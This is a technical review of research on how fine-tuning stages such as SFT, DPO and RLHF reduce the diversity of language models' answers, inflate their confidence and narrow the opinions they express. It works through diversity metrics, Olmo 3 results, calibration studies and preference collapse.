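Suppose a user asks whether a town should close its main street to cars, and a model gives three answers:

1. "The town should close the street."
2. "Yes, ban cars there."
3. "The town should not close the street."

The simplest measure is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) divided by the total number. For single words, answers 1 and 2 have 9 distinct words out of 10, or 0.90, and answers 1 and 3 have 6 out of 13, or 0.46. The pair that agrees therefore scores about twice as high as the pair that disagrees. Long texts also repeat more words by chance, and an adjusted version of the measure corrects for this.

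The second measure, semantic diversity, represents each answer as a vector called a sentence embedding. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Embeddings can capture that answers 1 and 2 agree, but they will probably also place answers 1 and 3 close together, because those answers share a subject and most of their words.

The average distance also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a model's answers fall into two equally common and completely unrelated groups, the average is about 0.5. With four groups it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposed a measure that gives 2, 4 and 8 for these cases. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all n answers, divides it by n and finds its eigenvalues, which sum to one. The score is e raised to the entropy of those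 eigenvalues. For unrelated groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares, so a 90–10 split scores 1.38.

The Vendi score can differ from the number of distinct ideas in a set of answers. If 16 answers all lie at a distance of 0.12 from one another, they score 1.9, although they might all paraphrase one idea. The score also gives little weight to rare answers, so 15 identical answers and one unrelated answer score only 1.26. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants that give rare items more weight, and one of these would raise the second score to 1.86.

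The fourth measure, from *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022), is based on a classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the version that Karouzos and colleagues use, a set of answers scores near 0 if the answers imply one another, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. This is the only one of the four measures designed to separate answer 1 from answer 3, but it can't distinguish a range of opinions from random contradictions. It also compares sentences by their position, so two essays that make the same points in a different order can look unrelated.

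*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes a way to test diversity measures. Crowdworkers wrote sets of replies with either similar or different content, varying the wording in both cases. A good measure of content diversity should distinguish the two kinds of set. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that measures of content stayed accurate for both good and bad text, while measures of wording did not. This matters because fine-tuning changes quality and diversity at the same time.

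### An early result on summaries

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the variety of summaries that a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote of Reddit posts. Summaries of the same post were less diverse than after supervised fine-tuning, as measured by both distinct n-grams and embedding distance, but the contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference. This isn't too surprising, since two accurate summaries of one post shouldn't contradict each other.

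They also sampled 16 summaries of each post from the supervised model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across different posts, the selected summaries were about as varied as the supervised model's ordinary output, or more so. The reward model alone therefore can't explain why RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike.

In a second task, which was to follow general instructions, they found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that the measures work poorly on long answers, and RLHF also made answers longer.

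Kirk and colleagues found that raising β lowered the variety of summaries of the same post. Of their results, this one fits the theory least well. According to the target formula, a larger β moves the target towards the supervised model, which was the more varied of the two models. Variety could fall at first as β rises, but if training reached its target, variety would have to recover at a large enough β. Either they didn't raise β far enough to see this recovery, or training fell short of the target.

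### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about which stage of training causes the loss. Karouzos and colleagues report that Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop at DPO in story-writing, that *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* pointed to the reward step in creative tasks, and that Dang and colleagues pointed to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning.

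Karouzos and colleagues' own study is the most detailed so far. It uses the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage of training. They compared 13 of these models on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt. The models follow three routes from the same base model:

- Think starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning.
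- Instruct goes through the same three stages with different data. Its supervised examples come from a wider range of sources and omit the reasoning.
- RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six versions with different rewards or training lengths.

The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over the 15 tasks.

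| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining at the end | 38 | 34 |

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but it also learned much less than the final Think model. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the base model was right 56% of the time, the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, and the Think model 93%. A judge model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. A model that still behaves much like its base model will keep most of its diversity, so RL-Zero's high diversity does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless and supervised fine-tuning is to blame.

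The average also includes some large losses. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, the RL-Zero version with general rewards kept only 49% of the base model's diversity. In the Instruct route, DPO raised diversity on GSM8K, but reinforcement learning then removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

In absolute terms, DPO removes nearly six times as much diversity in Instruct as in Think, but Instruct had more diversity when DPO began. As a share of that starting diversity, the losses are 37% in Instruct and 11% in Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model already gives nearly the same answer every time, the preferred and rejected answers are so alike that DPO has little to change. The two routes also used different preference pairs for DPO, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

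These figures come from one family of models at one size, with a single training run for each route. The sampling temperature was 0.6 throughout, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At that setting, the base model's outputs would probably have been more varied and the measured losses larger. The Instruct route also isn't independent of the Think route, because its supervised stage starts from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning.

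### Narrow data as a cause

A forward-KL fit to narrow demonstrations can explain a 62% loss during supervised fine-tuning, but the reward formulas can't, because that stage uses no reward. Suppose the teachers in the four-answer example write A nine times out of ten and B once. A model that fits their answers exactly has 1.4 effective answers, compared with 3.4 for the reference model. The ratio of A to B rises from 2.5 to 9, although the two answers are equally good.

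The overlap between the Think and Instruct routes gives some support to this explanation. The −38% for Instruct is relative to the base model, but its supervised stage started from a model that had already lost 62%. Training on broader data therefore raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. A forward-KL fit should produce such a recovery when the new demonstrations are more varied than the model's current answers.

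Rewards may still have contributed indirectly. One of Think's two teachers, DeepSeek-R1, had been trained with reinforcement learning, which may have narrowed the range of its solutions. A student trained to imitate those solutions would then also produce a narrower range, even without any reward training of its own.

Longer supervised training can also reduce diversity. A model that perfectly fits a dataset with one answer per prompt gives that answer every time. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a moderately trained model with one whose training continued until the loss was almost zero. The average entropy of the next token fell from 0.184 to 0.024. Accuracy on a single attempt at MATH-500 barely rose, from 15.2% to 15.8%, while the gain from several attempts shrank from 15.3 to 11.2 percentage points.

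Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers, but they didn't test this directly. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) tested it on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each prompt had twelve solutions, either from twelve teachers or from one. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on twelve teachers did better on logic puzzles and mathematics when it could make many attempts. Selecting varied solutions from a single teacher also helped. So narrow data can limit a model in ways that later reward training doesn't fix.

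It is less clear that broader data would leave a finished model more varied. Think and Instruct ended with 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data affects when diversity falls but not its final level. However, two training routes that share a checkpoint are fairly weak evidence that different routes end at a similar level.

### Meaning, wording and hidden reasoning

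Olmo 3 mainly loses diversity of meaning. Its average semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score also fell, from about 3.4 to 1.8, but Karouzos and colleagues computed it from the same embeddings as semantic diversity, so it isn't independent confirmation.

They describe variety of wording as stable or rising. For the final Think model, their figures show a rise on ten tasks and a fall on five, and four of those five involve mathematics or programming. The increases are largest on open-ended tasks such as story-writing. Part of the rise may be because base models tend to repeat themselves within a single long answer, which also lowers a count of distinct n-grams.

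The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning makes the answers less diverse, Karouzos and colleagues made the models start with an empty reasoning section and go straight to the answer. They measured only the final answers, both with and without the reasoning. The table shows semantic diversity on eight of the tasks.

| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning | Instruct |
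|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of forum posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.207 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.072 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.081 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 0.202 |
| PRISM (contested topics) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.353 | 0.075 | 0.089 | 0.115 |
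| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.078 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.093 |

In Karouzos and colleagues' figures, suppressing the reasoning increased diversity on all three summarization tasks, which contradicts their conclusion that it doesn't restore diversity on any task. On TL;DR, diversity doubled and almost reached the base model's level. The change was much smaller on the other 12 tasks, and on HumanEval diversity fell by half.

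The recovered variety may not be worth much. Without reasoning, the model's win rate on CNN/DailyMail summaries fell by 48%, so many of the new summaries were probably worse. On most tasks, the results support the view that the narrowing is built into the model's weights and doesn't depend on the reasoning format.

### Removed errors and narrower good answers

Exact filtering, which would remove bad answers and leave the good ones as varied as before, can't be the whole explanation for the loss of diversity in fine-tuning, especially outside programming. Karouzos and colleagues found that 57–64% of the loss in semantic diversity remained among correct answers in mathematics, and 38% on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The share was higher on IFEval and much lower on HumanEval.

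On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7, compared with 1.3–1.6 for the fine-tuned models. This comparison probably understates the narrowing, because larger sets tend to have higher Vendi scores and the base model averaged only 8.5 correct answers out of 16, while the fine-tuned models averaged about 15.

Narrowing also reduces the benefit of majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among several samples. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, though Think was already at 93% and had little room to improve. The comparison is fairer on MATH-Algebra, where Think without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think without reasoning.

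Even so, a fine-tuned model can give a user more good answers that differ from one another. Shypula and colleagues found this in creative writing as well as in programming. For the stories, a judge model scored the quality of each one from 0 to 1 and the similarity of each pair. The measured diversity of a pair was

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

Preference-tuned models were much less varied than models with only supervised fine-tuning when the measure left out the quality terms, but they scored much higher when it included them.

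Both can be true because quality enters the formula twice, so doubling it offsets a drop in variety to a quarter of its previous level. Two stories with a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.128, and so do two nearly identical stories with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.8. Whether the higher quality makes up for the lost variety depends on what the user wants, and someone who needs several good story ideas may well not value the two pairs equally.

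Their pairwise measure for programs has a more serious flaw, because it counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that writes the same working program in 16 of 32 attempts and fails in the other 16 scores 0.52, while a model that writes that program all 32 times scores 0. A count of distinct working programs is the better guide because it gives the same result in both cases.

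These findings are compatible with those of Karouzos and colleagues, because the valid programs from the preference-tuned models were still more alike. The pass@k results for RLVR involve the same trade-off between reliability and variety.

### Contested questions

PRISM contains prompts about values and controversial topics, where a narrower range of answers could mean that a model has stopped expressing some points of view. Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity on PRISM and 79% on TruthfulQA. Karouzos and colleagues discuss both as tests of value pluralism, but the TruthfulQA figure is hard to interpret as a loss of perspectives because TruthfulQA's questions have true answers and many of the alternatives are popular myths.

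Even on TruthfulQA, though, a narrower model isn't necessarily more truthful. For every model, taking the most common of 16 answers gave lower accuracy than taking a single answer. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models settling on the misconception that a question is designed to test.

They attribute the loss on PRISM to two teachers being unable to represent the full range of perspectives. But Instruct learned from more sources and finished with almost the same semantic diversity as Think (0.090 against 0.091). The broader data helped at first, as Instruct scored 0.141 after supervised fine-tuning, but most of that advantage disappeared during DPO.

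On PRISM, Think's contradiction measure stayed above 1, meaning its answers contradicted one another more than they agreed, while Instruct's fell below 1. Karouzos and colleagues can't say whether Think was expressing different opinions or was merely inconsistent. Surveys in which models choose between stated opinions test this more directly.

### Agreement between different models

All of these comparisons concern variety within one model. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 models and found that different models often give similar answers too. Using several models therefore recovers less variety than it would if each model settled on a different answer.

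The researchers chose 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries and drew 50 answers to each from every model, at a temperature of 1.0. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models' answers, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, though models from the same developer are the most likely to give matching answers.

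These figures need a baseline that accounts for the shared request, which makes answers similar even if their ideas differ. Random answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of sharing a request on answers from 43 of the original models. It used clusters of embeddings and, separately, labels from Claude Fable 5 to find answers to the same request with different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.72 using the clusters and 0.70 using the labels. The low end of the range that Jiang and colleagues report for two models is therefore about the same as the similarity between answers with different ideas.

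Some real convergence remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs did, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. In that study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, 90% of the answers compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters, a river and a weaver, but only 3% of the answers used a weaving metaphor.

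People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a common human habit rather than being narrower than people. Neither study has the human baseline needed to tell which is true. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

The theory of reweighting describes one model at a time, but it also predicts that random drift makes individual models repetitive without making them more like one another. Suppose many separate training runs start from the filtered version of the four-answer example, in which A, B and C have probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Answers from two different runs initially match 47% of the time. If sampling noise then leaves each model repeating a single answer of its own, answers from different runs still match only 47% of the time.

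A shared reward makes separate runs more likely to give the same answer. When two runs start from the same reference model and train on the same rewards, their answers match 34% of the time before training, 79% of the time at the target for β = 0.05, and almost always at the target for β = 0.01. Gradient steps that favour the leading answer would also push separate models toward the same answer, provided that it leads in each.

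Outputs from different models are nearly as similar as outputs from the same model, which suggests a shared cause, and noise alone is unlikely to explain it. Developers use different reference models and reward models, but they train on overlapping web text and sometimes on output from one another's models, and their raters may share a taste for familiar text. The theory takes the reference probabilities and rewards as given, so it doesn't show which of these factors matters most. Jiang and colleagues list shared data and contamination from synthetic text as possible causes but say the causes are unclear.

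The study also compares finished models with one another, not each model before and after fine-tuning. If base models from different developers already tend to give the same answers, even perfect filtering would preserve that agreement. Giving the same 100 requests to pairs of base and fine-tuned models would show how much fine-tuning adds to the agreement.

Models may still be able to give the answers that are missing from their usual output. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the requests for metaphors, for example by asking the model to think of the obvious comparison and then avoid it. Among answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

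## Calibration before and after alignment

When training makes a model's answers less varied, it also changes the probabilities that people use to judge the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, often into ten groups, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. A model that is always 97% confident but right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.37.

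### How rewarding accuracy inflates confidence

Suppose a model can't distinguish between many questions, and for each it gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model is calibrated, so the top candidate is right on 60% of these questions. A checker gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Because the model can't distinguish between the questions, training can respond only to each candidate's average reward, which is p for a candidate with probability p.

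Each round of exact RWR multiplies probability by reward, so after n rounds

πₙ ∝ p × pⁿ = pⁿ⁺¹

Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so n rounds of training have the same effect as sampling from the original model at a temperature of 1/(n + 1). After four rounds, the probabilities are about 0.97, 0.03 and 0.0001, but the top answer is still right only 60% of the time. The model gives its best guess more often, which raises the accuracy of a sampled answer from 46% to 59%, but the average probability of the answer it gives rises much more, from 0.46 to 0.94.

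For the KL-regularized objective, the same reasoning gives the target

π* ∝ p exp(p/β)

At β = 1 the three probabilities become 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. At β = 0.1 they become 0.975, 0.024 and 0.001, which is close to the result of four rounds of RWR.

This is consistent with the earlier result that filtering preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers. In that case, the model could learn a separate distribution for each prompt. Confidence inflates when the model has to share one distribution among questions whose answers it doesn't know.

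When a model trains on its own successes, a candidate answer is kept only if it is both sampled and right. Each has probability p, so the candidate's share after one round is proportional to p², which inflates the model's confidence in the most likely answer. Imitating the right answers from a dataset would not have this effect, because the dataset contains the three candidates in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

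### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a model that reports its true chance of being right. One example is the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the true chance is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest at q = p. With a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 60% scores 0.24 on average, and one that states 97% scores 0.38. A plain accuracy reward ignores q altogether.

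The logarithmic loss used in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning is also a proper scoring rule. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use this fact to explain why base models are calibrated. If a model gives 70% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time, lowering that confidence to 60% would reduce its loss by about 0.02 per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. Their explanation also relies on the plausible assumption that pretraining finds such easy improvements.

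### Token probabilities

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case, because the whole answer is a single token, such as "B". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large base models were well calibrated when the question listed lettered options, but that models fine-tuned with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note that the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also documented a loss of calibration after RLHF.

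More recent open models show the same pattern. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. ECE rose for all five models, including from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

If the paper's main results are right, inflated confidence accounts for only part of that increase, because Mistral-Nemo's accuracy also fell, from 57.7% to 47.6%. But an appendix covering four of the five models contradicts the main results. There, accuracy rises after fine-tuning and many of the ECE values are different. ECE still increases several-fold in both versions, so the increase seems real, though its size is uncertain.

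Huang and colleagues also followed the Tülu 3 version of Llama 3.1 through its training stages. In the table, an answer counts as confident if its score was at least 0.95.

| Stage | Confident answers (% of questions) | Confident answers that were wrong (%) | Entropy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8 | 4.1 | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 | 8.0 | 2.82 |
| DPO | 24.1 | 11.6 | 2.15 |
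| RLVR | 28.5 | 13.5 | 1.94 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that the number of confident errors rose from 63 to 852. Much of that increase occurred because the model was confident far more often, but the error rate among confident answers also roughly tripled, to well above the 5% that a calibrated model would have at most.

Supervised fine-tuning also made calibration worse here, even though its logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule. The loss encourages calibration only on data like the training data, and a broad set of instructions may not resemble obscure trivia.

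The chat format, which marks the turns of the user and the model, also contributes to the increase in confident errors. Huang and colleagues found that Llama 3 made 18 confident errors as a base model and 637 after fine-tuning with the chat format, but only 108 after fine-tuning without it. Across three models, removing the format eliminated between 49% and 85% of the increase. These counts don't support their conclusion that the changed weights caused most of the increase.

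On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, changing the weights hurt calibration much more than adding the chat format did. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models. Average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without the chat format and 0.22 with it.

None of these comparisons isolates the training objective. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) came closer by training Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. They averaged the results over seven tasks. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

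| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so much of the damage may have come before the experiment.

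The result for supervised fine-tuning is impressive but somewhat special, because training directly targeted the quantity that the test measured. On open-ended tasks, confidence was the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The training data included such questions, so supervised training applied a proper scoring rule to that probability. A reward for judging correctly has a different optimum. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the best policy is to say "Yes" every time.

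Xie and colleagues put the improvement to practical use by letting the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions for which the original model looked up documents rose only from 25% to 31%, because its confidence was usually near 0 or 1. For the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, the share rose from 2% to 84%. By looking up documents for 58% of questions, this model got 95% of the accuracy gain available from always doing so.

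### Raising the temperature

If training has only sharpened the probabilities, a higher temperature should restore the original ones. After n rounds of exact RWR, a temperature of n + 1 recovers the original distribution for every question. In the example, a temperature of 5 turns 0.97, 0.03 and 0.0001 back into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

A single temperature can only approximately repair the calibration of the KL-regularized target, because different questions need different temperatures. At β = 0.1, a question with two almost equally likely answers needs a temperature of about 6, while one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 needs about 4.6. If training has changed which answer is most likely, no temperature can change it back.

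Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected their RLHF model's calibration on three different evaluations. Sharpening of that size would raise the probability of the top answer in the example from 0.6 to 0.84. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

Temperature scaling still works well for newer models on multiple-choice questions. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted one temperature per model using labelled MMLU questions. Expected calibration error fell from 0.108 to 0.015 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.167 to 0.023 for Qwen2.5-14B.

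They also compared the tuned and base models layer by layer. When both chose the same answer, their intermediate predictions were similar and the tuned model was only more confident, as expected from sharpening. When they chose different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at an intermediate layer, so training does more than sharpen. A fitted temperature still brings the overall ECE close to zero because it can remove average overconfidence whatever the cause.

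A stricter test is to fit the temperature on one task and use it on another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, argue that it often doesn't carry over. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. Their method improved calibration by 10% to 50% or more over earlier methods. These results are evidence against the single power that exact RWR predicts, but weaker evidence against the KL-regularized version, in which the right temperature already varies from question to question.

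Huang and colleagues found that many confident errors recurred when they resampled, but they used temperatures no higher than 1.0. At 1.0, a model samples from its own sharpened distribution, so the experiment doesn't show whether a higher temperature would help.

### Agreement among samples

Token probabilities are hard to interpret when one answer can take many forms, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues instead sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

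In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, including the smallest. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and they were usually overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the supervised model it started from were better calibrated. This is consistent with the distinction between proper scoring rules, such as the cross-entropy loss used to train the base and supervised models, and other objectives, such as the DPO loss.

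Asking base models to reason step by step also hurt their calibration in mathematics, but by making them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, yet many samples disagreed with it. Sharpening would improve calibration in such a case, so the prediction that reward training causes overconfidence depends on starting from a calibrated model.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts this failure. To adjust its confidence from the first token onwards, a model must in effect already have an estimate of how likely it is to reach each answer. That is feasible for a question about a capital city, but not for a problem the model has yet to work through. They tested the idea by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

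### Stated confidence

A chat user usually sees only what the model writes about its confidence, not its probabilities or 50 samples. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared this written confidence with two measures based on probabilities. The table shows ECE on MMLU, averaged over their six pairs of models.

| Measure of confidence | Base models | Tuned models with chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
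| Probability of "true" when asked about an answer | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

For the last two measures, the models had to rate all four options, three of which were wrong, so a model that stated 85% for every option would have an ECE of 0.60. Stated confidence was already poorly calibrated in the base models, and fine-tuning made it worse, so the sharpening argument has no calibrated starting point here.

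Confidence also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer in the model's own turn, the model's stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. On a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. Sharpening can't explain this, because the weights, the question and the answer were the same. The result suggests that presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right could be an easy remedy for overconfidence.

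Reward models can discourage hedging directly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, emphatically confident ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. A policy trained on these scores would learn to drop its hedges but not to add emphasis. Even at the highest possible temperature, language models still favored confident expressions over hedged ones.

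### Training for calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put a proper scoring rule into the reward. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives

a − (q − a)²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the best q is p, and the expected reward is then p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

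Some proper scoring rules can give the model a higher reward for being wrong on purpose. With the logarithmic loss in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% has an expected reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded scoring rule, suitably scaled, avoids this problem.

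They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy (%) | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
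| With the confidence reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

Ordinary RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA, the training task, and raised it on the other tasks, but it made the model more confident on both. Its ECE equals its error rate in both cases, which is what a model would get by stating nearly 100% confidence every time. The base model's average confidence can't have been above about 93% in either case. ECE fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose so much.

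The confidence reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy, but the ECE on other tasks was still large, at 0.21. The reward also doesn't increase diversity. At the optimum, the model reports its uncertainty accurately but still gives its top answer every time, so token probabilities and agreement among samples would remain inflated.

Other methods target the probabilities directly. Huang and colleagues limited how far DPO can widen the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer, and made the limit tighter where the reference model is uncertain. Over ten passes through the data, ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.41 under standard DPO and to 0.36 with the limit. The final difference of 0.047 equals the difference in accuracy (47.6% with the limit, 42.9% without), so average confidence was probably about the same. The model trained with the limit still made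 657 fewer confident errors.

Jin and colleagues fine-tune a model on correct answers while adjusting temperature-like settings to raise its entropy on other questions. They report that this helps particularly on unfamiliar kinds of question. Entropy isn't a proper scoring rule, though, so raising it helps an overconfident model only up to a point, beyond which the model becomes underconfident.

### Guessing is a different measurement

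A model's guess rate is how often it answers wrongly, instead of declining, on the questions it doesn't get right. It doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test, gets 40 right and states 40% confidence each time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its guess rate is 100%. Another model answers only 42 of the questions, gets 40 right and states 60% confidence each time. Its guess rate is 3% (2 of 60), but its confidence is 35 points below its accuracy.

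Two equally calibrated models can also guess at different rates because their developers reward abstention differently. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", a model should always guess. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores -1 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

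## Narrowed opinions in fine-tuned models

Researchers can compare the spread of a model's answers to opinion questions with the spread of people's answers, even though these questions have no correct answers against which to check the model's confidence. Fine-tuned models' answers usually vary much less than people's. The RLHF objective predicts some of this narrowing, because a small β turns a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers.

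### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer expressing view X to one expressing view Y. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is then log 1.5, or 0.405. At β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the ratio of X to Y by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model also splits 60–40, the final ratio is about 86 to 1, and X appears in 98.9% of answers.

| Reference model's share for X | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
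|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 36.8% |

Only an even reference model with β = 1 reproduces the raters' split.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a minority preference practically disappears. They attribute it to the reference model, whose biases the KL penalty carries into the target even if the reward model is perfect. This explanation fits β = 1, where a view that the reference model gives 1% of the time rises only to 1.5%, although most raters prefer it. At β = 0.1, however, even a model that starts from a neutral reference ends up giving the majority view 98.3% of the time, so most of the loss of the minority view comes from the small β.

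Their evidence for collapse is also less informative about opinions than it seems. For random pairs of answers, their reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. But the probability of a view is the total probability of all the texts that express it, and two long answers can differ enormously in probability while expressing the same view.

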